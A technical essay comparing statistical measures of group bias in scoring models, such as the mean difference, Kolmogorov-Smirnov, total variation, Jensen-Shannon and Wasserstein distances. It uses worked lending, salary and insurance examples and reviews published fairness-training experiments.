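The standardized measure has been used before in US credit discrimination work, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022). But its value depends on the spread of the scores as much as on the gap. Suppose two salary models both score women $5,000 below men on average, but the standard deviation is $10,000 in the first and $25,000 in the second. Their standardized differences are 0.5 and 0.2, on opposite sides of the 0.3 that some reviewers use as a warning level. If the score sets someone's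 pay, the two models do the same harm, even though their standardized differences are far apart. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, the standardized difference is more useful, because losing $5,000 moves a woman further down the ranking in the first model, where scores are closer together.

### Splitting a bias among input features

An analyst who finds a gap of $5,000 will want to know where it came from, and a measure in dollars can be split into dollar amounts for each input. The usual tool is SHAP, a method that explains a single prediction by giving each input feature a contribution. The contribution is the feature's Shapley value, an idea from game theory: the change in the prediction when the model learns that feature, averaged over every order in which it could learn them all. Contributions have the same units as the prediction, and they add up to the difference between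 the prediction and a fixed baseline:

score = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature n

Averaging this equation within each group and subtracting one group from the other removes the baseline. What remains is

mean difference (with sign) = gap in average contribution of feature 1 + … + gap in average contribution of feature n

The salary model that Ghosh and colleagues invented for their case study adds $5,000 for each year of relevant experience and $20,000 for a postgraduate degree. Suppose men average one more year of relevant experience, women are 10 percentage points more likely to have the degree, and the other features have equal averages. Experience then contributes $5,000 to the gap in men's favour and education contributes −$2,000, for a total gap of $3,000. Ghosh and colleagues use the same arithmetic within each bin of QDD. They point out that it takes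 little computation, because the analyst calculates each person's contributions once and can reuse them for any pair of groups.

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide to the software, tests the method on 10,000 simulated loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on their sex. In one run, the simulation understates women's incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000. The model then predicts a higher average risk for women, and splitting the gap by input traces it to reported income. In another run, two errors push women's scores in opposite directions and leave no measurable gap in total, but both errors still appear in the split.

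The guide warns that the split in the first run would look the same if women really did earn less, so the split can show where a gap arises but not whether the data are wrong. The simulation measures risk in log-odds, so the contributions are in log-odds too. These are the units of the score, as the criterion requires, but few loan officers could say whether a gap of 0.3 log-odds is large.

The subtraction splits the mean difference by feature because averages add up. W1 has the same units, but its values for the individual features don't always sum to its value for the predictions. Suppose one feature raises every woman's predicted salary by $1,000, another lowers it by $1,000, and neither affects men. W1 is $1,000 for each feature's contributions but $0 for the salaries. To get parts that sum to W1, Miroshnikov and colleagues apply the Shapley value to the bias itself, treating the features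 as players and W1 as the total to share out. This takes much more computation because the calculation must be repeated for every pair of groups.

Measures without units can also be split among features. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) defines Shapley values that sum to the difference in acceptance rates, so each feature gets a number of percentage points. When a measure has units, each part is an amount of money or risk, which an analyst can compare with what is at stake for the applicant.

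A clean split also doesn't test demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that equal average contributions are neither sufficient nor necessary for it. If the score depends on one feature, groups A and C have a $0 gap in that feature's average contribution even though their incomes are distributed differently, so equal averages are not sufficient. The example of the two features that cancel shows that equal averages are not necessary, as *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) also argues.

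### Comparing models with different scales

The main objection to units is that they get in the way of comparisons. A bank may have one model that predicts income in dollars, another that predicts the chance of default and a third that gives a credit score from 300 to 850. Gaps of $5,000, 0.05 and 27.5 points cannot be put in order of size. Becker and colleagues raise this problem even for models that do the same job, because their score distributions can differ so much. (They also offer a rank-based version of W1 that no monotone rescaling can change.)

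In the 2021 version of their paper, Miroshnikov and colleagues propose to normalise W1:

normalised bias = g(W1 / L)

L is a reference length on the score scale, and g is a strictly increasing link function that leaves values up to 0.5 unchanged and compresses larger ones so that they approach 1. When W1 is at most half of L, the result is therefore W1 as a fraction of L. The suggested L is the largest score if scores have an upper limit, and twice the standard deviation of everybody's scores if they don't. Probabilities need no adjustment, because W1 between them is already between 0 and 1.

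Both suggestions have side effects. If L is the largest score, the $5,000 gap between A and B becomes 5,000 / 80,000, or about 0.06. Adding $20,000 to everyone's income lowers this to 0.05 although the gap is still $5,000, so the measure now fails the shift test. Dividing by the length of the range, as Becker and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but an observed range can depend on a single person. If A and B each had 10,000 members with the same spread of incomes as before, one newcomer with $1,000,000 would change W1 by less than $100 but make the range about fifteen times as long.

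Setting L to twice the standard deviation makes it less sensitive to one newcomer in a large group, but can remove all information about the size of the gap. Suppose two equally large groups have different scores, and everyone within a group has the same score. The standard deviation is then half the gap, so W1 / L is 1 whether the groups are $1 or $30,000 apart. JS was unhelpful for incomes for the same reason. If one group instead contains only a tenth of the people, W1 / L is about 1.67, so the result also depends on the groups' relative sizes, which don't affect W1.

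How much information normalising loses depends on how L is set. If a company fixes L at $100,000 in advance, normalising only changes the unit. A value of 0.05 always means $5,000, and the measure still doubles when the scores double, until g takes effect. If the company recalculates L from the scores, doubling every score also doubles L, so the measure stays the same while the gap grows from $5,000 to $10,000. This is useful for comparing two models with different scales, but when a company monitors one salary model over time, it could hide the change that matters most to the people the model scores.

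Dividing by L preserves any split of the bias among features, since it divides every part by the same number, but once the link function g starts to compress the values, the normalised parts no longer add up to the normalised total. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore explain the bias in its original units. Even a perfect normalisation would make only the numbers comparable, not their effects on applicants. A gap of 5% of the range may mean a few dollars a month under one model and the loss of a mortgage under another.

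## Zero only when the two groups' scores are distributed alike

A bias measure, whatever its units, should be 0 when the two groups' scores have identical distributions, and only then. Han and colleagues' sufficiency criterion requires both conditions. The FairCanary list requires only the second, that a measure of 0 guarantees identical distributions.

It is easy to make a measure 0 for identical groups, but several popular measures are also 0 for groups with very different scores. The mean difference, the threshold gap, KS, TV, JS and W1 each compare the same property of the two distributions, so they are 0 when the distributions are identical, although estimates from finite samples are rarely exactly 0. The acceptance-rate ratio is 1 for identical groups, but subtracting 1 fixes that.

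KS, TV, JS and W1 are each 0 only when the two groups' scores have the same distribution. If KS is 0, the two CDFs agree at every cut-off, so the distributions are the same. TV is never smaller than KS, so a TV of 0 has the same implication. JS is 0 only if each group's distribution matches the equal mixture of the two, in which case the groups match each other. W1 is the area between the two CDFs, and a gap at a single point has no area. But a CDF is continuous from the right, so two CDFs that differ at some score also differ over a short stretch just above it, which makes W1 positive.

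### Zeros that hide a difference

The threshold gap is 0 at any cut-off where the two groups' CDFs meet. Ghosh and colleagues describe two hypothetical groups in which about 95% of each group scores 10 or less. If a model selects everyone at or below 10, the acceptance rates are equal. If the cut-off moves to 8, the model selects about 90% of one group and 60% of the other, a gap of 30 percentage points. A firm that can choose its cut-off after seeing the scores could pick the one where the acceptance rates are equal.

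The mean difference doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it can hide even larger gaps. Take two groups of five people:

- Group H: 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9
- Group K: 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6

Both groups have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts one person in five from H and four in five from K. An analyst who checked only the means and standard deviations would miss this 60-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates. Han and colleagues describe the problem in terms of moments, which are the averages of the scores, their squares, their cubes and so on. Two distributions of scores between 0 and 1 are the same only if all their moments match, and the mean difference compares only the first.

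They also prove that, for scores between 0 and 1 with continuous CDFs, the mean difference equals the threshold gap at some cut-off. If the mean difference is 2 points, the threshold gap must therefore be 2 points somewhere on the scale, but it may be larger or smaller at the cut-off a lender will use.

Insurers can bring the mean difference to 0 with a simple adjustment. In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) use real motor-insurance data in which the chance of a claim is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Raising every woman's prediction by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3% gives both groups the overall average. Charpentier and colleagues consider this a little too simple because it ignores the other differences between the groups. Multiplying all of a group's scores by one number makes the two distributions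 match only if they differed only in scale. They call equal averages "weak" demographic parity and equal distributions "strong" demographic parity, and the Wasserstein distance is 0 only under the strong version.

Another common measure is the AUC between groups, which comes from the Mann-Whitney test. It is the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher, so the bias is the distance from 0.5. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the Mann-Whitney statistic, KS and the Wasserstein distance among the tools earlier researchers used to measure demographic parity.

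The AUC fails for groups A and C from the worked example. Of the 16 possible pairs of a member of A and a member of C, the member of A scores higher in six, the member of C scores higher in six, and four are ties, so the AUC is (6 + 2) / 16 = 0.5. The AUC does detect the difference between H and K, where it is 0.36, so it isn't simply the mean difference in another form. It can also be 0.5 when the averages differ. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group score 0.4 and half score 1, each group has the higher score in half the comparisons, even though the averages are 0.5 and 0.7.

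*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses the AUC differently, which can fix this problem. It trains a classifier to predict which group a person belongs to and measures the AUC of the predictions. Half of A has a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and nobody in C does. A good classifier would learn this, so its AUC would be 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.5 only if the two groups' distributions are the same. But a poor choice of classifier brings the problem back. A logistic regression whose only input is the score can rank people by score or in reverse order, and either ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 for A and C.

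QDD, the binned measure in FairCanary, has a similar weakness when it uses few bins. With two bins, it separates A from C, but not A from a group of four people who score 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The lower half of each group averages 0.3 and the upper half averages 0.7, so QDD is 0 in both bins, although W1 is 0.1. More bins make this coincidence less likely, but only bins of one person each rule it out.

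### Positive, negative and net bias

The mean difference fails because gaps in opposite directions cancel, and W1 makes it possible to say exactly how much has cancelled. Suppose that higher scores are better, and let d(p) be the gap between the groups at rank p:

d(p) = F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)

At some ranks the first group may be ahead, so d(p) is positive. At others the second group may be ahead. Adding up the two kinds of gap separately gives

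bias favouring group 1 = ∫ d(p) dp, over the ranks where d(p) > 0

bias favouring group 2 = ∫ −d(p) dp, over the ranks where d(p) < 0

In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues define group 1 as the group the law does not single out for protection, such as men. They call the amount in its favour the positive bias and the amount in favour of the protected group the negative bias. The net bias is the positive bias minus the negative bias. If lower scores are better, as with a predicted risk of default, the signs swap.

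W1 averages the size of d(p) over all ranks, so it counts both amounts in full:

W1 = positive bias + negative bias

The net bias averages d(p) with its sign, which gives the signed mean difference:

net bias = positive bias − negative bias = average of group 1 − average of group 2

Subtracting the size of the net bias from W1 leaves twice the smaller of the two parts:

W1 − mean difference = 2 × (the smaller of positive and negative bias)

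If one group scores at least as high as the other at every rank, the smaller part is 0 and the mean difference equals W1. If each group scores higher at some ranks, the mean difference is less than W1, and it is 0 whenever the two parts are equal, however large they are.

| First group against second | Favouring the first | Favouring the second | W1 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
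| A against C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| H against K | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the same split works with cut-offs instead of ranks. The positive bias sums the threshold gaps at the cut-offs where group 1 has the better acceptance rate, and the negative bias sums them where group 2 does. Between A and C, A has the better acceptance rate at cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.8, because only A has anyone at 0.8. C has the better rate at cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.4, because only A has anyone at 0.2. Each range is 0.2 wide with a gap of 0.25, so the bias is 0.05 in each direction.

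This pattern is common when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulate it with a single characteristic X, which follows a normal distribution with mean 5 in both groups but varies more in the protected group. A person's risk is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(X − 5))

Someone with X = 5 has a risk of 0.5, and because X is symmetrical around 5, each group's risks are symmetrical around 0.5 and average 0.5. The AUC between the groups is also 0.5, as is each group's acceptance rate at a cut-off of 0.5. By all three measures, the true risks contain no bias. But the protected group has more people at both extremes, so a lender that accepts only risks below 0.1 would favour the protected group, and one that rejects only risks above 0.9 would favour the other. When Miroshnikov and colleagues trained a model on data simulated this way, its scores contained both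 positive and negative bias.

The size of the hidden bias is easy to calculate when the scores themselves follow normal distributions. Charpentier and colleagues give the formula for W2, the version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the gaps:

W2² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The mean difference covers only the first term. Suppose a model predicts salaries averaging $60,000 for two groups, with standard deviations of $10,000 and $15,000. The mean difference is $0, but W2 is $5,000 and W1 is about $4,000, with about $2,000 favouring each group. About 9.1% of the second group has a predicted salary above $80,000, compared with 2.3% of the first, and the same percentages apply below $40,000. If an employer shortlisted people for senior jobs when their predicted salary was above $80,000, members of the second group would be about four times as likely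 to make the list.

### Which group is worse off

W1 is a single continuous number with the zero property, so it cannot show which group is ahead. Reporting the positive and negative bias separately avoids this problem. Both are 0 only when the distributions coincide, and together they show whether a disparity runs one way, as between A and B, or both ways, as between A and C. An analyst can calculate them from W1 and the signed mean difference without returning to the scores, since one is half their sum and the other is half their difference.

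Charpentier and colleagues mention a proposal to give TV a direction also, by dropping the absolute value, but this leaves its value unchanged. The measure would become the largest amount by which one named group's share of members with scores in any given set exceeds the other group's share. If group 2's share is 30 percentage points higher than group 1's for some set of scores, group 1's share is 30 points higher for the scores outside that set. The largest excess is therefore the same whichever group is named, and it equals TV.

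Dropping the absolute value does work for KS, because KS considers only sets of the form "everyone at or below t", and the people outside such a set don't form a set of that form. For A and B, the largest threshold gap in A's favour is 0.25 and the largest in B's favour is 0. For A and C, the largest gap is 0.25 in each direction.

With more than two groups, Han and colleagues average the measure over all pairs. The values are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the average is 0 only if every group has the same distribution. Miroshnikov and colleagues compare each protected group with a reference group and take a weighted average. They extend this to equalized odds by comparing groups separately for each outcome. Their definition allows weights of 0, so the total can be 0 even when a group with no weight has scores that differ from everyone else's.

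### What happened when models were trained on the mean difference

A misleading zero does more damage when developers train a model to reach it. Han and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the two measures they recommend, both of which have the zero property. The first is the area between the probability density curves, or ABPC. With f and g as the densities of the two groups' scores,

ABPC = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

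ABPC is twice TV, so it runs from 0 to 2, or 0% to 200%. The second area, between the cumulative density curves (ABCC), equals W1 for scores between 0 and 1. Both areas also measure the least movement needed to turn one group's score distribution into the other's. ABCC counts each move by its distance, while ABPC counts every move as 2, however short it is.

The experiment used four sets of US census records and a collection of celebrity photographs. On each, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a neural network, repeating the training on the census data ten times. One version aimed only at accuracy. Another added the mean difference to the quantity that training minimises, as a penalty. The last was adversarial, which means that a second network tried to guess each person's group from the score while the first network learned to make the guesses fail. On the Adult dataset, where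 the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the averages for men against women were:

| | Accuracy only | Mean-difference penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.52% | 85.03% | 76.34% |
| Threshold gap | 21.84% | 15.58% | 0.31% |
| Mean difference | 25.93% | 1.30% | 0.56% |
| ABPC | 98.62% | 80.62% | 87.92% |

The penalty reduced the mean difference by 95% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, but it reduced ABPC by only 18%. The threshold gap was still more than 15 points, so a user of the penalized model would still have accepted men and women at clearly different rates.

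The contrast between 1.30% and 80.62% exaggerates how much bias the mean difference missed, because ABPC responds weakly when scores move closer together without coinciding. In the results by race on the same dataset, for example, the penalty lowered ABPC by only 4%, from 64.65% to 62.21%, but lowered ABCC by 46%, from 20.03% to 10.79%. The adversarial model's ABPC for gender is also hard to interpret because it varied widely between runs, with a reported spread of 43 points around the average. That model was about as accurate as one that predicts nobody earns more than $50,000.

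ABCC gives a fairer test of cancellation, because it exceeds the mean difference by exactly twice the smaller of the positive and negative bias. On ACS-Income, a newer census dataset, the penalty reduced both the mean difference between men and women and ABCC from 7.97% to 1.60%. One group stayed ahead throughout, so no bias cancelled out. By race, the mean difference fell to 1.66% and ABCC to 2.48%, so the smaller of the two biases was about 0.4 points. The most extreme result came from the photographs. In one comparison, the penalty cut the mean difference from 41.87% to 2.00% but ABCC only to 22.42%, leaving over 10 points of bias in each direction. How much bias can remain when the mean difference is zero evidently depends a great deal on the data.

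The ABPC figures for the photographs can't be right. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no score can move further than 1, so W1 is at most TV and ABPC must be at least twice ABCC. But Han and colleagues report an ABPC of 43.61% and an ABCC of 41.87% for the accuracy-only model in the same comparison. The likely cause is their code, which smooths each group's scores into a curve and then measures the area only between 0 and 1. If many scores are close to 0 or 1, much of the smoothed curve falls outside that range. ABCC needs no smoothing, so it does not have this problem.

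Han and colleagues also used W1 to find where on the score scale the bias occurs. For each move in the transport plan with the least total movement, they multiplied the share of people moved by the distance and plotted the results. For the accuracy-only model on ACS-Income, one group had a surplus of people with scores around 0.5 and 0.9, whom the plan moved to around 0.2 and 0.6. Unlike the W1 value or the positive and negative totals, a plot like this can help a developer decide which part of the model to examine.

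Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use ABCC alongside the older measures in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. They report that the difference in averages is still the most widely used penalty for matching the groups' predictions during training. Their own penalty is a divergence that, like JS, is 0 only when the two distributions are the same.

### When equality at every score is too much to ask

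Some users don't need the zero property. If a lender will only ever use a cut-off of 0.5, groups A and C receive exactly the same treatment, and a W1 of 0.1 reflects differences that affect nobody. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), which is about allocating scarce resources, accepts that a measure tied to one cut-off is fragile, but argues that ABPC and ABCC are "too rigid" because they enforce parity across the whole range of scores. Enforcing it can also reduce accuracy. The adversarial model lost nine points of accuracy on Adult, and a lender with a fixed cut-off would lose some of that accuracy to equalise scores that never change a decision.

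One compromise is to require equality only over the cut-offs that somebody might use, from a to b:

bias from a to b = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt, for t from a to b

Between A and C, this is 0 for cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.05 for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. It is 0 only when the groups have the same acceptance rate at every cut-off strictly between a and b. This is a narrower form of the zero property, but a zero still guarantees equality wherever equality affects a decision. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) also seeks parity in only part of the distribution, the tails, and tests its method on predictions about crime, house prices and law students.

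The compromise depends on forecasting correctly how people will use the score. A bank that uses the score to set interest rates, or moves its cut-off when losses rise, may soon need parity outside the range its analysts checked. When a credit bureau sells a score to many lenders, nobody can specify the range in advance, so the case for equality at every score is much stronger.

Even a true zero doesn't guarantee that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. Suppose a lender scores men by their ability to repay, then assigns the same set of scores to women at random. The group distributions are identical, so W1, KS, TV and JS are all 0. Yet many women who would repay get low scores, and the lender rejects them. Equalized odds would reveal the problem because it compares the groups separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted, and men who repaid would score higher on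 average than women who repaid.

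## Small changes in scores should make small changes in the measure

Miroshnikov and colleagues explain continuity with an example in which everyone in one group scores x and everyone in the other scores x + ε. W1 and the mean difference both equal ε, so they shrink to 0 as ε does. KS, however, is 1 for any ε above 0, because some cut-off accepts one whole group and rejects the other. The groups also have no score in common, so TV is 1, JS is 1 bit and KL divergence is infinite. These values are the same whether ε is 0.1 or a billionth, and they drop to 0 only when ε is exactly 0.

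The same jump causes trouble when developers train models to imitate a distribution. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) considers two parallel lines a distance θ apart, where training should move one onto the other. JS is log 2, or 1 bit, at every θ except 0, so an algorithm that adjusts θ in small steps cannot use JS to find the right direction. The Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the lines get closer.

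### Geometric continuity

Miroshnikov and colleagues made the continuity requirement precise in the 2021 version of *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. Let T_ε be a rule that moves each score x to a new score T_ε(x). The rule changes scores only within some bounded interval, and the largest distance it moves any score shrinks to 0 as ε does. Write μ for a group distribution before the move and μ_ε for the same group's distribution afterwards. A bias measure M is geometrically continuous if, for every μ and every such family of rules,

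M(μ, μ_ε) → 0 as ε → 0

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance has this property and that KS does not. The proof for W1 is short. One way to turn μ into μ_ε is to send each person from x to T_ε(x). W1 is the cost of the cheapest transport plan, so it cannot exceed the cost of this one:

W1(μ, μ_ε) ≤ average of |x − T_ε(x)| ≤ largest |x − T_ε(x)|

The last quantity shrinks to 0, so W1 does too. (The printed proof also covers W2 and higher orders. It leaves out an exponent there, but restoring it gives the same limit on the distance.)

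KS fails this requirement even for changes that leave every ranking intact. Suppose everyone in the group has the score x₀, and let T_ε(x) = x + εφ(x), where φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x₀ and 0 outside a bounded interval. This rule moves everyone to x₀ + ε, so KS between the old and new distributions is 1 for every ε above 0. The slope of φ stays below 1, so for small ε the rule never changes the order of two scores.

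The definition compares a group with an altered copy of itself, but analysts compare two different groups. By the triangle inequality, if no score in one group moves by more than δ, W1 between that group and an unchanged group changes by at most δ. If an update to a salary model changes each prediction by at most $50, W1 between men and women changes by at most $100, even if the two groups' predictions move in opposite directions.

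### Scores that are spread out

The examples so far put everyone in a group at the same score. KS, TV, JS and KL behave much better when scores vary smoothly. Take two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose averages are ε apart. For small ε:

| Measure | One score per group, ε apart | Normal distributions, ε apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | ε | ε |
| W1 | ε | ε |
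| KS | 1 | about 0.4ε |
| TV | 1 | about 0.4ε |
| JS | 1 bit | about ε²/8 nats, or 0.18ε² bits |
| KL | infinite | ε²/2 nats |

Every measure in the last column goes to 0 as ε goes to 0. KS is about 0.4ε because both CDFs rise by about 0.4 per unit of score near the middle, so a sideways shift of ε creates a vertical gap of about 0.4ε. TV equals KS here because the two density curves cross only once.

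JS shrinks with the square of the gap, which can make a moderate difference look negligible. Suppose predicted salaries have a standard deviation of $10,000 in both groups. If the averages are $1,000 apart, KS is about 0.04 and JS is about 0.0018 bits. If they are $100 apart, KS falls to a tenth of that and JS to a hundredth. A company that set its alarm at 0.01 bits would get no alert until the gap reached about $2,400.

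Smooth scores also let W1 limit KS. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the following inequality, which applies when one group's density never exceeds C:

KS ≤ √(2C × W1)

To see why, suppose the CDFs are a height k apart at some score. The CDF of the group with the limited density can rise by at most C per unit of score, so it cannot close the gap in a distance shorter than k/C. The area between the curves is therefore at least that of a triangle with height k and base k/C. W1 is the area between the curves, so it is at least k²/(2C). Rearranging gives the inequality.

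KS can equal this limit. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that C is 1, and the other group's scores are the same except that every score below 0.1 is replaced by 0. Then KS is 0.1 and W1 is 0.005, so the limit, √(2 × 0.005), is also 0.1. The square root makes this a weak guarantee in practice, because W1 must fall to a hundredth of its value to reduce the limit on KS to a tenth of its value.

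Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves a slightly looser version, 2√(C × W1), and tests the idea by training a neural network on a dataset about law students. The training penalized the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal representations, the values the network computes on the way to a prediction. Without the penalty, KS between the groups' predictions averaged 0.296 over five runs. As the weight on the penalty rose from 0.1 to 10, KS fell from 0.222 to 0.048, while the overall error hardly changed. The lowest figure is imprecise, with a spread of 0.059 between runs, but KS fell with each increase in the weight. Neither inequality applies to a model that gives many people the same score, because its density has no limit C.

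### Scores that many people share

Pagès and Panloup (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, show that KS can stay large as score differences shrink if part of a group shares exactly the same score, called an atom. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while in the other group half score 0.5 and half score slightly more. As the higher score approaches 0.5, W1 shrinks to 0 but KS stays at 0.5. They also point out that KS does shrink to 0 when the scores approach a distribution with a continuous CDF, so KS fails only where there are atoms.

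Atoms are common in practice. A decision tree sorts applicants into a limited number of end points, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same score, so its CDFs are step functions. Miroshnikov and colleagues mention models with "ragged CDFs" as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that 30% of men and 30% of women are in a leaf with a score of 0.62, and that the two distributions also match everywhere else, so every measure is 0. After retraining, the tree splits the leaf and gives the men 0.621 and the women 0.619. No score changes by more than 0.001, and W1 is only 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006. But KS and TV jump from 0 to 0.3, JS jumps to 0.3 bits, and KL becomes infinite.

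Rounded scores also have atoms. On a credit-score scale from 300 to 850, few people share any one value, so shifting one group's scores by one point changes KS very little. Decile scores, which give only the tenth of the population a person falls in, put about 10% of people at each value, so separating the two groups at one value could change KS by as much as 0.1. TV and JS can change much more. If a lender adds half a point to one group's credit scores and leaves the other group's as whole numbers, the groups have no values in common, so TV is 1 and JS is 1 bit.

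Rounding can also make W1 jump. If everyone in one group has a credit score of 649.4 and everyone in the other has 649.6, rounding to whole points raises W1 from 0.2 to 1. W1 is continuous in the scores used to compute it, but those scores may not be continuous in the model's original output. Rounding changes each score by at most half a point, so it changes W1 by at most 1 point. But it can change KS by its full range. If everyone in one group has 649.6 and everyone in the other has 650.4, both scores round to 650 and KS falls from 1 to 0.

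In *Statistical Distances and Their Role in Robustness*, Markatou, Chen and colleagues (2016) define one version of this requirement. They call a distance "discretization robust" if a continuous distribution and its rounded version get closer as the rounding gets finer. This matters to them because real data are always discrete, even when the theory behind them is continuous. They prove that KS is discretization robust. TV and JS are not. For example, suppose both groups' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one group's scores are then rounded down to two decimal places. W1 is 0.005 and KS is 0.01, but TV is 1 and JS is 1 bit, and keeping more decimal places would not lower TV or JS. Software usually bins or smooths the scores before it calculates JS, so the result depends on the bins or the smoothing.

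TV and JS fail this requirement together because each goes to 0 whenever the other does. *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses* (2023) uses the fact that JS, in bits, is never more than TV, and shows that TV also goes to 0 whenever JS does. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls TV too crude for some comparisons, especially of distributions with atoms.

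A measure that ignores distance can fall, indicating less bias, while the groups' scores move apart. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example in which TV falls and the Wasserstein distance rises. In a simple case, everyone in group 1 scores 0.5 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.51. A developer then changes the model so that half of group 2 score 0.5 and the other half score 0.1. TV and KS fall from 1 to 0.5, and JS falls from 1 bit to 0.31, but W1 rises from 0.01 to 0.2.

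### When a tiny gap decides every case

There is a good case for KS in that example. Before the change, a cut-off of 0.505 would have accepted all of group 2 and nobody from group 1. That difference of 100 percentage points in acceptance rates matters, even if the gap of 0.01 in the scores is trivial. KS reports this worst case, while W1 averages it with all the cut-offs that treat the groups alike.

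The choice between W1 and KS depends on how the score affects people. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.049 for every man and 0.051 for every woman. W1 is 0.002 and KS is 1. If a lender charges $50 a year more for each extra percentage point of risk, each woman pays $10 a year more than each man, and W1 describes the disparity well. If the lender instead rejects anyone with a risk above 0.05, it rejects every woman and no man, and KS describes the disparity well.

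*Metrizing Fairness*, by Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, explains this difference using utility functions, which state how much a person benefits from each possible score. KS and W1 are each the largest difference in average benefit between two groups, taken over all the utility functions the measure allows. KS allows only all-or-nothing benefits that switch at a single cut-off. W1 allows any benefit that changes by at most 1 for each unit of score, which suits gradual benefits such as pay. To judge a model, the paper imagines an unborn person who doesn't know which group they will belong to or which utility function they will have. That person would call the model fair to within ε if the groups' average benefits differed by at most ε for every allowed function.

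KS is the conventional choice. Zhao, like Rychener and colleagues, starts from a definition of approximate demographic parity that requires KS to be at most ε. But Rychener and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer KS to other measures of this kind. That seems right in general, though particular uses do provide reasons for a preference.

KS is better when one unknown cut-off will decide every case, or when someone could choose the cut-off after seeing the scores. If KS is 0.03, no cut-off can produce a gap of more than 3 percentage points. A small W1 does not rule out a large gap at some cut-off unless the density of the scores is limited. W1 is better when a score sets a price, a salary or a credit limit, because KS can be 1 even when the difference in money is a few cents.

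W1 can also be useful when a cut-off is uncertain, provided that the uncertainty is spread out. If the probability density of the cut-off never exceeds c, then

expected threshold gap ≤ c × W1

Suppose the lender's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so c is 10. The expected gap between the men and women is then 10 × 0.002, or 2 percentage points, because the cut-off has only a 2% chance of falling between their scores. If the lender is certain to use 0.05, no finite c applies, and the gap is 100 points. A small W1 is therefore least reassuring when scores are bunched and lenders all favour the same round number.

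Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, note that common measures of group fairness are discontinuous because they depend on yes-or-no decisions. Their guarantees assume that the share of people within a short distance of the decision boundary is at most proportional to that distance. Analysts who know a lender's cut-off can check whether this assumption is plausible by counting the applicants just above and just below it. If a fifth of one group scores within a hundredth of a point of the cut-off, a very small change to the model could shift the threshold gap by 20 percentage points.

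### Extreme values

Geometric continuity concerns changes in which everyone's score moves a little. A change can also be small in that only a few people's scores move, but by a lot, perhaps because of a data-entry error. The ranking of the measures reverses for this second kind of change.

If a share η of one group's scores changes, the fraction of the group with scores in any given set changes by at most η. TV and KS between this group and any other therefore also change by at most η, however extreme the new values are. JS in bits is never more than TV, so if the two groups had identical score distributions before the change, JS is at most η bits afterwards. W1 also depends on how far the scores move, so if scores have no upper limit, neither does the change in W1.

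For example, suppose two groups have the same distribution of predicted incomes, and then an error multiplies the predictions for 1% of one group by 100. If this raises those people's average prediction from $50,000 to $5 million, W1 is 0.01 × $4,950,000 = $49,500, while KS and TV are at most 0.01. If the error multiplied the same predictions by 10,000, W1 would be about $5 million, and KS and TV would still be at most 0.01. The mean difference would equal W1, because the error only raises predictions. KL could become infinite, because the error can create predicted incomes that nobody in the other group has.

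W1 is much less sensitive to changes in scores when the scale is bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no score can change by more than 1, so changing the scores of a share η of a group changes W1 by at most η. W2 is more sensitive, with a limit of √η, because it squares the distances and takes the root at the end. The table shows the largest possible change in each measure when one group's scores change.

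| Measure | Every score moves by at most δ | A share η of scores moves any distance |
|---|---|---|
| W1, scores from 0 to 1 | δ | η |
| W2, scores from 0 to 1 | δ | √η |
| W1, unbounded scores | δ | no limit |
| Mean difference, unbounded scores | δ | no limit |
| KS and TV | 1 | η |

For predicted probabilities, W1 is stable under both kinds of change. An error in 1% of one group's scores can change W1 by at most 0.01 and W2 by at most 0.1. For scores without a natural maximum, such as incomes and insurance losses, an analyst has to decide which kind of stability matters more.

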